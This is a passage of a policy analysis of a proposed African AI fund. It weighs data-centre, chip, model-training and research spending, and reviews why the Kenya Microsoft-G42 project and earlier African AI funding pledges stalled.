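Ruto blames electricity. He said the site would need a third of Kenya's 3,000 MW of generating capacity, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" to switch it on. But the site would need that much only at its final size. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, a government investment agency, told a conference that the project was supposed to start at 100 MW and grow to 1 GW. The first stage would have used about 3% of national capacity.

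The budget is also too small for the final size. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion pays for about 26 MW of data centre capacity with computers, or 83 MW without them. A fully equipped 1 GW site would cost about $38 billion. Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity, since he was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other large projects.

A dispute over money better explains why the project failed to start. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported that the companies had asked the government to pay for a set amount of capacity each year, and that talks broke down when the government could not promise enough. Okoth, too, called the division of risk the main obstacle. He said the guarantees G42 wanted would have left taxpayers liable for a private investment. According to Semafor, the Kenyan treasury never approved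 the funding the technology ministry had requested.

According to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, the companies wanted such a promise because Kenyan businesses would not buy enough computing to support a $1 billion site, and because lenders increasingly insist on guaranteed revenue in places they consider risky.

Kenya's information ministry said in May that the project "is not failed or withdrawn," and The Next Web suggested that G42 could fund a smaller version and rent space to Microsoft. But by August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended. In September, Microsoft put a government relations specialist in charge of East Africa, and the headline of *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called Kenya the company's most stalled African project.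 Microsoft has meanwhile announced $329 million for its data centres and AI training in South Africa.

Work is progressing on a smaller Kenyan site, a 44 MW data centre at Tatu City, near Nairobi, where the telephone company Airtel broke ground in September 2025. Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City* puts the cost at $150 million and completion in July 2027, a few months later than planned. That is $3.4 million per megawatt, about a third of the usual construction cost in Nairobi, so the budget probably covers only a first phase and no AI chips.

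Power will still limit what Kenya can host. Kamau reports in *Kenya Power seeks new electricity producers to avert blackouts* that the grid has spare solar and wind power during the day and a major shortfall in the evening. A data centre running around the clock adds to that shortfall. It could train models in daylight and slow down after sunset, but then chips costing tens of thousands of dollars each would sit idle for part of every day.

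### Whether customers would fill the machines

An idle chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, because most of the expense is the purchase price. At about 500 chips per megawatt, Epoch AI's yearly ownership cost works out to $17,000 per chip, or $1.94 for every hour of the year. The owner has to recover the full $17,000 from the hours it sells.

| Share of hours sold | Cost per hour sold |
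|---|---|
| 80% | $2.43 |
| 40% | $4.85 |
| 20% | $9.70 |

High rental prices in Africa make building data centres there look attractive. Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks these prices, told the New Times that renting Nvidia's older H100 chip cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, against a world average of $7.32. She attributed the gap to limited supply and expensive energy. Energy can explain only a little of it, since a chip drawing 2 kilowatts at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour uses 60 cents of electricity an hour. Scarcity, small sites and costly finance are more likely causes, and a fund could help with all three.

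Owning beats renting abroad when the chips are busy enough. The break-even point is the owner's hourly cost divided by the rental price:

$1.94 ÷ $7.32 = 27%

An owner with American costs needs to keep its chips in use only 27% of the time to match the average world price. That figure is too low for African owners, because their costs are higher and large customers can negotiate prices well below the average. If the owner's cost doubled to $3.88 and foreign suppliers offered $5, the break-even point would rise to 78%. An owner can reach that level with steady work, such as running a national health service's software, but would struggle to reach it by serving a university whose demand comes in bursts before conference deadlines.

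Renting suits the university better. It can hire 1,000 chips for a month and then stop paying, and training data that contain no private records can go abroad without much difficulty. But the money leaves the continent in dollars, and the supplier or its government can end the service. Hospitals and tax offices have a stronger case for local machines, because they can keep using them and their own country's privacy laws apply.

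The Fund could also buy computing from African operators and give it to researchers. At the world average price, $100 million a year would rent about 1,560 chips around the clock. At current African prices it would rent only about 840, so the Fund would need to hold an open tender. A contract of that size would give a company like Cassava the guaranteed income that Microsoft wanted from Kenya, without making any one government liable for it.

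Cape Town and Olkaria suggest that African demand can keep thousands of chips in use in the right city, but can't yet fill a campus as large as the one planned for Kenya. That favours opening sites of a few megawatts and expanding each one once it is full. Small sites cost more per megawatt, but the extra cost is modest compared with that of a large site where chips age unused.

### Getting the chips

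Nvidia makes the chips in all of Cassava's announced projects, and the Fund would compete for them with much bigger customers. The equipment for 250 MW would cost about $6.5 billion, under 1% of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing this year. A combined order for several countries would still get better prices and delivery dates than separate orders of 200 chips from each of ten universities.

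American export rules are harder to plan for. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most African countries to roughly 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027, with exceptions for some trusted companies. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before it took effect. Under such a cap, the Fund would have had to spread its 125,000 chips across several countries. Nvidia chips do reach Cassava's sites in South Africa and Egypt. But over ten years the Fund would have to replace its chips at least once, under whatever export rules apply in the 2030s.

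### Semiconductors

Making chips in Africa would, in theory, reduce this dependence. Adesina named semiconductors among his priorities in October, but the cost depends greatly on which stage of production he means. India is spending heavily to build a chip industry and offers useful comparisons.

| Stage | Example | Approximate cost | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | One complex chip for an older manufacturing process | $50 million | 0.5% |
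| Packaging | Micron's plant in Gujarat | $2.75 billion | 28% |
| Fabrication | Tata's plant in Gujarat, for older types of chip | $11 billion | 110% |

Chip designers draw up the circuits and send the files to a factory abroad. The work requires engineers, expensive software and a customer. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that a complex design costs about $50 million on an older manufacturing process and more than $500 million on an advanced one. Simple chips for electricity meters or farm sensors cost far less to design. With $200 million over ten years, the Fund could train engineers at several universities, share software licences among them and pay factories to make the engineers' first chips. These chips would not replace Nvidia GPUs, but the work could create skilled jobs and some exports.

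Packaging plants cut finished silicon wafers into individual chips, then connect, enclose and test them. Micron, an American memory-chip company, agreed to pay up to $825 million of the cost of its Indian plant, and Indian governments are covering the rest. An African country might attract a smaller plant on similar terms. It would need reliable power, good customs service and a large manufacturer willing to send its wafers there.

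Fabrication, the manufacture of the wafers themselves, is out of reach. A plant like Tata's would use up the entire Fund without making the advanced chips that AI needs, and India's central government is paying half the cost of Tata's. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, plans to spend $165 billion on its factories and related facilities in Arizona. A fabrication plant also needs very pure water and uninterrupted electricity. Even a brief power cut can ruin wafers that have taken weeks to process.

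## Whether to build AI models or adapt existing ones

Adesina said in October that Africans should build AI as well as use it. Building could mean training a frontier model, training a smaller model from scratch, adapting someone else's open-weight model, or making products on top of foreign models. Training a frontier model would use up the whole Fund within months, while each of the other options would cost a small fraction of it. Adapting models currently gives the most for the money, though it leaves African developers relying on foreign companies to keep releasing them.

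### What each option costs

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. At that rate, the Fund would last about three months. Some of Anthropic's spending went on serving customers, so a single model costs less, but a frontier developer also has to pay for years of experiments and then for a successor a few months later.

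A smaller model is far cheaper. Developers estimate the computation with a rule of thumb:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with nearly 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on that much text takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *AfriqueLLM* that developers get about a third of that in practice. The training would therefore take 1.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $8 million at the world average rental price or $15 million at African prices. Salaries, experiments and failed runs might bring the total to $40 million.

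Companies outside the two leading AI countries already train models of this size and larger. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the Indian company Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March. In 2024, the South African company Lelapa AI trained a much smaller model, InkubaLM, with 0.4 billion parameters, for five African languages. Lelapa reported that InkubaLM beat many larger general models at judging whether a text was positive or negative, which is much easier than answering a patient's questions.

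The shortage of text in African languages is a bigger obstacle than the price. Yu and colleagues collected about 19 billion tokens in the 20 African languages with the most text online, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 800 times as much. An African model trained from scratch would therefore learn mostly from text in English, French and other non-African languages.

Adaptation avoids much of this problem. Developers download a finished model and continue training it on new text, so it keeps most of its general knowledge while it learns the new languages. Yu and colleagues did this with 26 billion tokens and up to 64 H100 chips. By the same rule of thumb, one run on their largest model takes about 1,900 chip-hours and costs $14,000 to $26,000.

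Products built on a foreign model need no training. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the price of a leading Chinese model as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. African users often pay more for the same content because their languages break into more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, but only 2.5 times as many with Google's Gemma 4. At $10 per million tokens, a thousand answers of 300 English tokens each cost $3. In Amharic, they would cost $22 with OpenAI's tokenizer and $7 with Google's. Hausa, which uses the Latin alphabet, needs only 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens as English with these two tokenizers.

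The staff numbers and total budgets in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | People | Data | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | About $10 billion a quarter at Anthropic's rate | Thousands | Much of the internet, plus private data | The whole model, but not the chips |
| Smaller model from scratch | $8–15 million for one run, perhaps $40 million in all | 20 to 50 | Trillions of tokens, mostly foreign | The model and its training data |
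| Adapted open-weight model | $14,000–26,000 for one run, perhaps $500,000 in all | 5 to 10 | Billions of tokens | A permanent copy, but no say over the next version |
| Product on a foreign model | A few dollars per million tokens, plus salaries | 2 to 10 | A few thousand examples for testing | The product only |

### Oramah's case for African models

In an October interview, THISDAY's *Benedict Oramah* (2026), the recently departed president of Afreximbank urged Africa to build its own AI models rather than keep supplying data to foreign technology companies. He also argued that Nigeria could use its cheap gas to power data centres and attract investment. Others made similar appeals that month. In Whitehead's *'Not Even a Producer of Data'* (2026), the researcher Yves Kokou said African countries should not settle for producing data. The Ghanaian businessman Sam Jonah warned that Africa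 could repeat with data the mistakes it made with gold, according to Graphic Online's *Africa must move from buying to building AI* (2026).

Oramah has backed this kind of argument with money before. He said Afreximbank had provided $18 billion to Aliko Dangote's businesses, mostly for the refinery near Lagos. When he first presented the refinery to the bank's board, he told members it was a matter of "continental pride and continental survival" more than of credit. A country with its own AI model could sell AI services instead of only data, just as a country with a refinery can sell petrol instead of only crude oil.

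But data differ from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. A Ghanaian company can still train on a collection of Twi recordings after an American company has copied it, whereas a refiner can use a barrel of crude only once. A model may also be out of date in a year, but a refinery can sell petrol for decades. Cheap gas would give Nigeria little advantage too, because electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of owning an AI data centre.

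Oramah's case is stronger on control. The company that trains a model decides which languages to prioritize, which questions the model refuses, and whether to publish the model. It also knows what text the model was trained on, which people who adapt the model usually cannot check.

Many African users could get the control they need without training a new model. In *Africa's AI future depends on what we choose to own* (2026), Brian Pinnock, an executive at the technology company The Cloud Crew, argues that Africa does not need the world's largest model and should decide where it needs control. For example, an education ministry that wants an AI tutor to teach Kenyan history in Swahili can adapt an existing model and run it on local chips.

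### How well African-language models work

General models perform worse in African languages than in English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared English with 14 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Wolof, on seven tasks that included mathematics, reading and translation. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
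|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, closed | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, closed | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, open-weight | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-weight | 70.0 | 39.6 | 30.4 |
| Lugha-Llama 8B, adapted for African languages | 31.3 | 21.0 | 10.3 |

These models are at least a year old, and newer ones probably do better. The gap also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 recognised what a user wanted almost as well in African languages as in English (84.4 against 87.8), but it was much worse at mathematics in African languages than in English (59.9 against 82.4). Azime and colleagues suspect that the gap is partly due to a lack of training text. African languages account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages, while Russian accounts for 13.3%.

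Yu and colleagues also tested Lugha-Llama, which scored 45.9, well above the 35.3 of the Llama model its developers had started from. Its poor result in the other test, where the general Gemma 2 scored nearly twice as high at about the same size, seems to count against adaptation, but a difference in method probably explains much of the gap between Lugha-Llama's two results. Yu and colleagues showed each model several worked examples before every question. Nobody had trained Lugha-Llama to follow instructions, and such a model often fails to answer in the required form without examples.

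Yu and colleagues got much larger gains with a better mixture of text. They limited each language to about 1 billion tokens and repeated the text of the smaller ones, so that Afrikaans, with 5.3 billion tokens, would not outweigh Tswana, with 92 million. They included English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to keep the models from getting worse at those languages. They also added computer code, mathematics, and articles that GPT-4.1 had translated into 17 African languages. Training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the full mixture raised its mathematics score from 24.1 to 30.9, while training it without the code, mathematics and translations lowered the score to 23.8.

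Their main results are averages over the 20 African languages.

| Model | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, for comparison | 60.7 | Not adapted |

The adapted version of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B beat a general Google model almost twice its size. It was much better at mathematics and translation, although Google's model still did better on general knowledge. Before the training, Qwen had been one of the weakest models in African languages, so developers should probably choose a base model more for its general ability than for its existing language skills. The training lowered the model's English score from 83.4 to 79.9, still about 16 points above its average in African languages.

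A model needs training text in each language it is adapted to. In a later experiment with a smaller model, Yu and colleagues tested five languages they had initially left out: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. The adapted model scored 32.0 in them, no better than the original model. When the researchers added these and 25 other languages to the training text, the score rose to 48.6, and performance in the first 20 languages did not fall. Hundreds of African languages remain uncovered, and many have almost no text online.

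Yu and colleagues did not train these adapted models to follow instructions, partly because African-language examples of good answers are scarce. The models are therefore not finished products, and a company that wanted a Yoruba health assistant would have to write or buy thousands of such examples and have nurses check them.

Many people would rather talk to an assistant than type, so speech recognition matters as much as text. *PazaBench* (2026) tested 52 speech models on African languages, 19 of which were trained only on English. Some of the fastest designs were also competitive in accuracy on the languages they supported, which should make voice services cheaper to run.

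Some useful systems may need very little hardware. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan to test translation in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two Namibian languages. It will compare the largest cloud models with ones small enough to run on a single local machine. The paper also describes Meyabase Translate, which Axel Mukwena built for Oshindonga with about 70,000 sentence pairs. If the local models do well, a Namibian clinic could translate its leaflets without a data centre.

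### Whether to wait for cheaper models

African developers can now download a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models. Raschka measured the lag from the date when a public closed model first reached Kimi's score on a combined index of tests. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

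Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so Raschka's estimate of three months may be too low. The gap may also be wider in Hausa or Amharic than in English, as it was between GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3.

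A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 19 H100 chips, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. Renting those servers for a year would cost about $1.5 million at the world average price and $2.8 million at African prices. A national health service could afford that, but a start-up would do better with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits on one chip.

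The cost of running AI models is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches that score, and slows to just under fivefold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year. A service that costs $1 million to run this year would cost $77,000 next year at a 13-fold rate, or $200,000 at a fivefold rate.

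These falls make it risky to spend heavily on any one model, because a free or cheap one may soon match it. For example, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model averaged 31.5 in the 20 African languages, and the Qwen 3.5 model of the same size averaged 46.0. Yu and colleagues had raised the older model's score by 23 points with their own training, and Qwen 3.5 provided more than half of that gain for free.

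Adaptation still raised the newer model's score by another 11 points, so waiting would not have been enough. In Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, the newer model scored only 32.3 until the researchers added text in those languages. Speakers of smaller languages could wait a long time for a foreign company to do this.

The text kept its value because Yu and colleagues could reuse it on the newer model. The Fund should therefore be slow to buy expensive models, but it should pay early for datasets and training, which do not become 13 times cheaper each year. It should also start any service that is already worth more than it costs, because a pupil who leaves school in 2027 would not benefit from a cheaper tutor in 2028.

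### If companies stop releasing open models

Adaptation depends on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. Moonshot had a practical reason to give away Kimi K3. Three days after the model's unveiling in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had used up its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the model lets other companies run it on their own chips and helps Moonshot compete with American rivals. If Moonshot had enough chips, it might prefer to serve those companies' customers itself.

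Meta has already moved away from releasing open-weight models. As of September, Llama 4 was its last, according to *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on technical ability, because developers need revenue to attract further investment.

If only the Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, African developers could switch to American ones, which are currently about three months further behind. If everyone stopped, existing copies would still work, but after two years the best of them would be about 27 months behind the best closed models. That might be fine for translating clinic leaflets, but it would be much worse for a bank defending itself against hackers with newer AI.

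The Fund could insure against this with a version of Oramah's proposal that fits its budget, paying one African team to train a smaller model from scratch every two years. At $40 million each, five models would cost $200 million over the decade, or 2% of the Fund. They would probably be worse than the best free models as long as new free ones kept coming out, but if those releases stopped, the team would know how to train the next model.

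### Paying for researchers, datasets and companies

All of these options need skilled people, and many who work on African languages have jobs outside Africa. Azime and colleagues wrote their report for Masakhane, the African research community, but three of the four authors also have posts at universities in Germany or Canada. Yu and colleagues work at institutions in Canada and Germany and at Microsoft. Canadian research bodies and the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funded their work, and Microsoft donated computing credits. There are few reliable counts of how many African AI researchers emigrate.

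Some specialists stay in Africa but work for foreign companies. Coker, an African data-centre executive, told Capacity that many of the coding teams behind global AI platforms include Africans who work remotely. Their salaries help the local economy, but their employers own the work they produce. Kate Kallot, the founder of Amini, told Energy Daily that young computer science graduates in countries like Kenya "lack the opportunity to practice their craft."

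University posts need permanent funding. If a five-year grant pays for a new professor in Kampala, the university has to find the salary in year six or lose the professor. An endowment avoids this by spending only its investment income. If a professor and two doctoral students cost $150,000 a year and the endowment earns 4% after inflation, each post needs $3.75 million. Two hundred posts would cost $750 million.

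**Research grants** can be smaller and last two or three years, but they have to cover computing. So few African specialists have reliable access to powerful computers that a grant covering only a salary would leave most of them waiting for chips. At the world average price, 5,000 chip-hours cost about $37,000 and would be enough to repeat the largest training run by Yu and colleagues twice, with some time left for tests. Charities already help some organisations with computing. Jacaranda Health, which provides health information to mothers in Kenya, said in a Rockefeller Foundation announcement that access to advanced computing on the continent would speed up its work on multilingual models and cut its costs.

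Grants may benefit the public greatly, but they earn the Fund nothing because researchers publish their results. If a scientist in Ibadan finds a better way to recognise Yoruba speech, every telephone company in Nigeria can use it without paying her.

**Public datasets** have the same problem, because anyone can copy them once they are online. The Fund could sell access instead, but the students and small companies who most need the data could not pay much. Google gave Signverse $2 million for its sign-language dataset. At that price, datasets in 50 languages would cost the Fund $100 million.

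Free datasets would also help the foreign companies that Oramah wants Africa to stop supplying. The Fund could use a licence that charges large companies and lets everyone else use the data for free, but the licence would be hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely tell what data a company used for training. An open dataset seems better for most languages, because if an American company uses it to improve a model's Wolof, people in Senegal benefit too.

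**Start-up equity** is the only one of these that could repay the Fund. Suppose the Fund invested $2 million in each of 100 companies. If 65 failed completely, 25 returned the original money and 10 returned ten times as much, the Fund would get back $250 million on its $200 million. Over ten years that is a return of just over 2% a year, far less than a Nigerian pension fund would accept. If five of the ten big successes failed instead, the Fund would lose $50 million.

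African founders also find it harder to grow their companies to the size that produces such successes. They face fragmented data, customers with little money and barriers to expanding across borders, as Whitehead (2026) described in *Africa's AI Challenge Is Not Technology. It Is Ecosystem Building*. A company that sells a farming assistant in Ghana may need new data, a new language and a new licence to sell it in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. The $200 million would also be a lot for this market, about two-fifths of what African start-ups in or near AI raised from 2021 to 2025. The Fund would need to invest the money over several years and could help founders find customers by asking governments to buy their products.

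## What happened to earlier African AI funding pledges

Adesina's proposal followed three other large AI funding plans for Africa. African governments endorsed a $60 billion fund in Kigali in April 2025, and the United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion that November. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a plan to raise up to $10 billion. No available report shows that any of the three has paid for an AI project in Africa. The oldest is 20 months old, and large funds often take years to make their first investment. But the Kigali fund, unlike the other two, also seems to lack an organisation that could receive money.

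### From announcement to working data centre

A new fund usually goes through seven steps before anyone benefits from it, and it can stall at each.

| Step | What happens | Why it may stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal vehicle | Founders set up a company, partnership or trust account that can hold money and sign contracts | Governments disagree about votes, taxes or the headquarters |
| 2. Manager | The founders hire people to find and check investments | Nobody wants to pay the staff before the fund has income |
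| 3. Signed commitments | Investors sign agreements to pay stated amounts | Ministries need budget approval, and each investor waits for another to go first |
| 4. First closing | The manager has enough signed money to start investing, and keeps raising more | Commitments fall short of the agreed minimum |
| 5. Approved projects | An investment committee accepts the terms of particular deals | Too few projects have permits, power and customers |
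| 6. Disbursement | Investors pay the fund, and the fund pays the projects | A borrower has not met the conditions of its loan, such as proving that it owns the land |
| 7. Operating assets | A data centre opens, or a service reaches its users | Construction runs late, or customers do not come |

Investors in a private fund normally keep their cash until the manager finds a project and asks for it, so a healthy fund with $1 billion of signed commitments might have only $30 million in the bank a year later. Having no manager or signed commitments two years after the fund's announcement is a worse sign.

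Many funds stall at the third step, because a minister can promise money at a summit but usually needs the finance ministry's approval to sign for it. An anchor investor is most useful at this step, since its signature gives other investors a reason to sign. The fifth step is the other common obstacle. Microsoft and G42 had the money for their Kenyan campus but could not agree with the government on who would pay for unused capacity.

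An existing bank can skip the first two steps and much of the third, because it already has legal status, staff and capital. The schemes run by the African Development Bank and Abu Dhabi have this advantage over the Kigali fund. Adesina's Fund would share that advantage if an existing institution agreed to host it.

### The $60 billion Kigali fund

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. At the summit, the country's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said she hoped for a fund through which African countries and their partners would commit to raising money for compute, talent and energy, allAfrica reported. Wamkele Mene, head of the African Continental Free Trade Area secretariat, supported the idea. James Mwangi, chief executive of the Kenyan banking group Equity, said he would rally private companies to invest in shared digital infrastructure.

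The summit produced a declaration on 4 April, signed by 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital development. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text and lists the signatories. Of the African Union's members that also belong to the United Nations, only Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are missing from the list. Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, helped organise the declaration, and the Gates Foundation supported its launch, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025).

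The signatories wrote that a $60 billion fund "will be established" but did not say who would establish it, though they made most of their promises in the first person, such as "We shall establish regional data centers". The fund is to draw on public, private and philanthropic capital and invest in infrastructure, companies, training and research. They set no amount for any source, no deadline and no penalty for failing to pay.

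The 52 governments therefore gave the fund political support but no financial commitment. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* more accurately called the $60 billion an ambition. Split equally among the signatory countries, the sum would be about $1.15 billion each, nearly twice the $589 million Rwanda expects to gain from its national AI policy over five years. Governments could contribute far less if private investors supplied most of the money, but raising $60 billion from them at the African Development Bank's 2024 rate of $4.3 billion a year would take about 14 years.

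Nine months after the summit, the fund was still mostly a plan. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) found no funding formula, no public timetable for raising the money and no agreed division between governments, development banks and private investors. A Senegalese official had told reporters in May 2025 that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit, and blamed unclear governance. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful and saw the fund's costing as a sign of serious intent.

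The signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee, and News Ghana described the council as the fund's intended overseer. The organisers had planned to name its members before the Kigali summit but postponed the announcement to July. Its structure and authority were still unclear in mid-January 2026. A council of experts would not be enough on its own, because someone also has to sign contracts and answer for losses.

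News Ghana gives corruption as another reason for donors to hesitate. Some signatories, including South Sudan and Equatorial Guinea, rank among the world's most corruption-prone states, and earlier digital projects have lost much of their money to opaque contracts. It recommends public disclosure of every investment and outside audits protected from national politics. The founders could write these rules at little expense before they raise any money.

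No available report since then shows a legal vehicle, a manager or a signed contribution. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a separate group, the AI Leaders Collective, to turn the continent's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). Smart Africa is clearly still working on AI, but the new group does not bring the fund closer to receiving its first contribution.

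### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched their initiative at the Nairobi AI Forum on 9 and 10 February 2026. According to Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026), they and their private partners want to mobilise "up to" $10 billion by 2035, so a smaller total would still fit the wording. The bank planned to spend the following ten months on a roadshow to recruit governments, companies and other partners.

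The plan follows the bank's productivity report, which names five enablers, or conditions for benefiting from AI:

- **Data** that different organisations can exchange and use.
- **Compute**, along with the rest of the digital infrastructure.
- **Skills** to build, run and use AI systems.
- **Trust**, meaning systems and rules that people are willing to rely on.
- **Capital** to pay for the other four.

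The bank calls the five enablers interlinked. A hospital with good software and fast chips gains little if its patient records are on paper or its nurses do not trust the results. This is a good reason to fund several enablers in the same country at once, but the partners have not said how they would divide the $10 billion among the enablers. The plan could cover both training teachers and building data centres, which have very different costs.

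#### Where the 40 million jobs come from

At the launch, the partners linked the money to as many as 40 million new jobs by 2035. The number comes from the same productivity report, which the consulting firm Bazara Tech researched for the bank. BusinessDay reported the estimate as 35 million to 40 million new digital jobs if AI adoption accelerates.

The 40 million jobs are a forecast for the whole African economy, and $10 billion amounts to only $250 per job. The forecast assumes that all five enablers are in place and that businesses across the continent also invest their own money. The initiative could help with this, but most of the jobs could not be credited to it.

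Other forecasts are much lower. At the Kigali summit, allAfrica reported an estimate that AI could create 500,000 jobs a year in Africa. That would be 5 million jobs over ten years, an eighth of the bank's upper figure of 40 million. It is also unclear whether the 40 million is net of the jobs AI would eliminate.

*AI Strategies and the Informal Economy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, says the forecast depends on whether governments plan for informal workers, such as street traders and unregistered farm labourers. AI may automate fewer of their jobs, but they may also gain less from it. A bookkeeping assistant could help a registered shop in Accra get a bank loan but do little for a trader who keeps no books and has no bank account.

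In October the partners lowered the forecast from 40 million jobs to 25 million without explaining why. The amount of money stayed the same, so the implied cost per job rose from $250 to $400. Even 25 million jobs would be substantial for a continent where more than 300 million young people will reach working age within ten years. But a forecast that fell by 15 million jobs in eight months is a poor basis for judging what any fund would achieve.

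#### The move to implementation

After UNDP visited the bank's headquarters in October, the partners said they would start with five unnamed countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027, according to UNDP's press release.

They plan three stages in each country. First, they will study where AI could raise productivity. Next, they will identify public and private projects and get them ready for investors to finance. Finally, they will bring governments, investors and regional bodies together on what they call a partnership investment platform. In Ghana, for instance, they might find that cocoa farmers lose crops to a treatable disease, prepare a voice service in Twi that helps farmers recognise it, and introduce the service's developers to a lender.

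The target is $1 billion a year over the next decade. A decade from October 2026 ends in 2036, a year after the original 2035 deadline. To reach $10 billion in the nine years from 2027 to 2035, the partners would need to raise about $1.1 billion a year.

It is also unclear what money the partners will count towards their target. In English, they speak of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, while the French version, carried in allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), uses the word for mobilising. Orchestrating could include money that governments and companies had already planned to spend. For example, if Kenya's treasury had budgeted $30 million for digital health records and the partners helped design the project, they could count it all even though Kenya spent nothing extra.

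No available report records a signed contribution from the bank, UNDP or anyone else. When the bank published the productivity report in December 2025, its technology manager, Nicholas Williams, said the bank was "ready to release investment", according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost*, which quotes no amount from him. In October the partners were still inviting governments, development finance institutions, private investors and charities to join.

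They have still paid for staff, travel and at least some preparation, and they are already running a related programme for digital public infrastructure, the basic systems for things like identity and payments. The bank also lends to technology projects in its ordinary business and could later count some of those loans towards the initiative. Because the money may never pass through a single account, outsiders will need a list of projects, with the amount and date of each payment, to tell whether the initiative is working.

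The initiative has made reasonable progress in its first ten months, but the harder task of raising the money remains. It has hosts, staff and a work plan, and the partners have started by preparing projects, a stage at which many funds stall.

### The $1 billion from the United Arab Emirates

The UAE announced its AI for Development initiative at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa's AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit* (Amonimo, 2025) names the Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX) and the UAE's foreign aid agency as the initiative's managers. The offer includes finance, technical expertise and access to computing power, according to EnterpriseAM.

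ADEX is the export-financing arm of the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, a state body, and its main job is to help Emirati companies sell abroad. It will combine investment with export credit, which is finance that helps a foreign customer buy from the lender's own country. For example, a Zambian ministry might borrow $20 million to buy a school tutoring system from a company in Abu Dhabi. The company would receive the money, and Zambian taxpayers would owe the debt.

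The most detailed terms appear in The National's *Adex leads joint UAE-Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), which the newspaper produced in partnership with the Abu Dhabi fund. It describes a Multilateral Innovation Fund that would use blended finance to reduce the risk of African AI projects. Initial Emirati anchor capital is "projected at $1 billion", which is weaker than a signed commitment. It is unclear whether the export credit is part of that $1 billion or additional to it.

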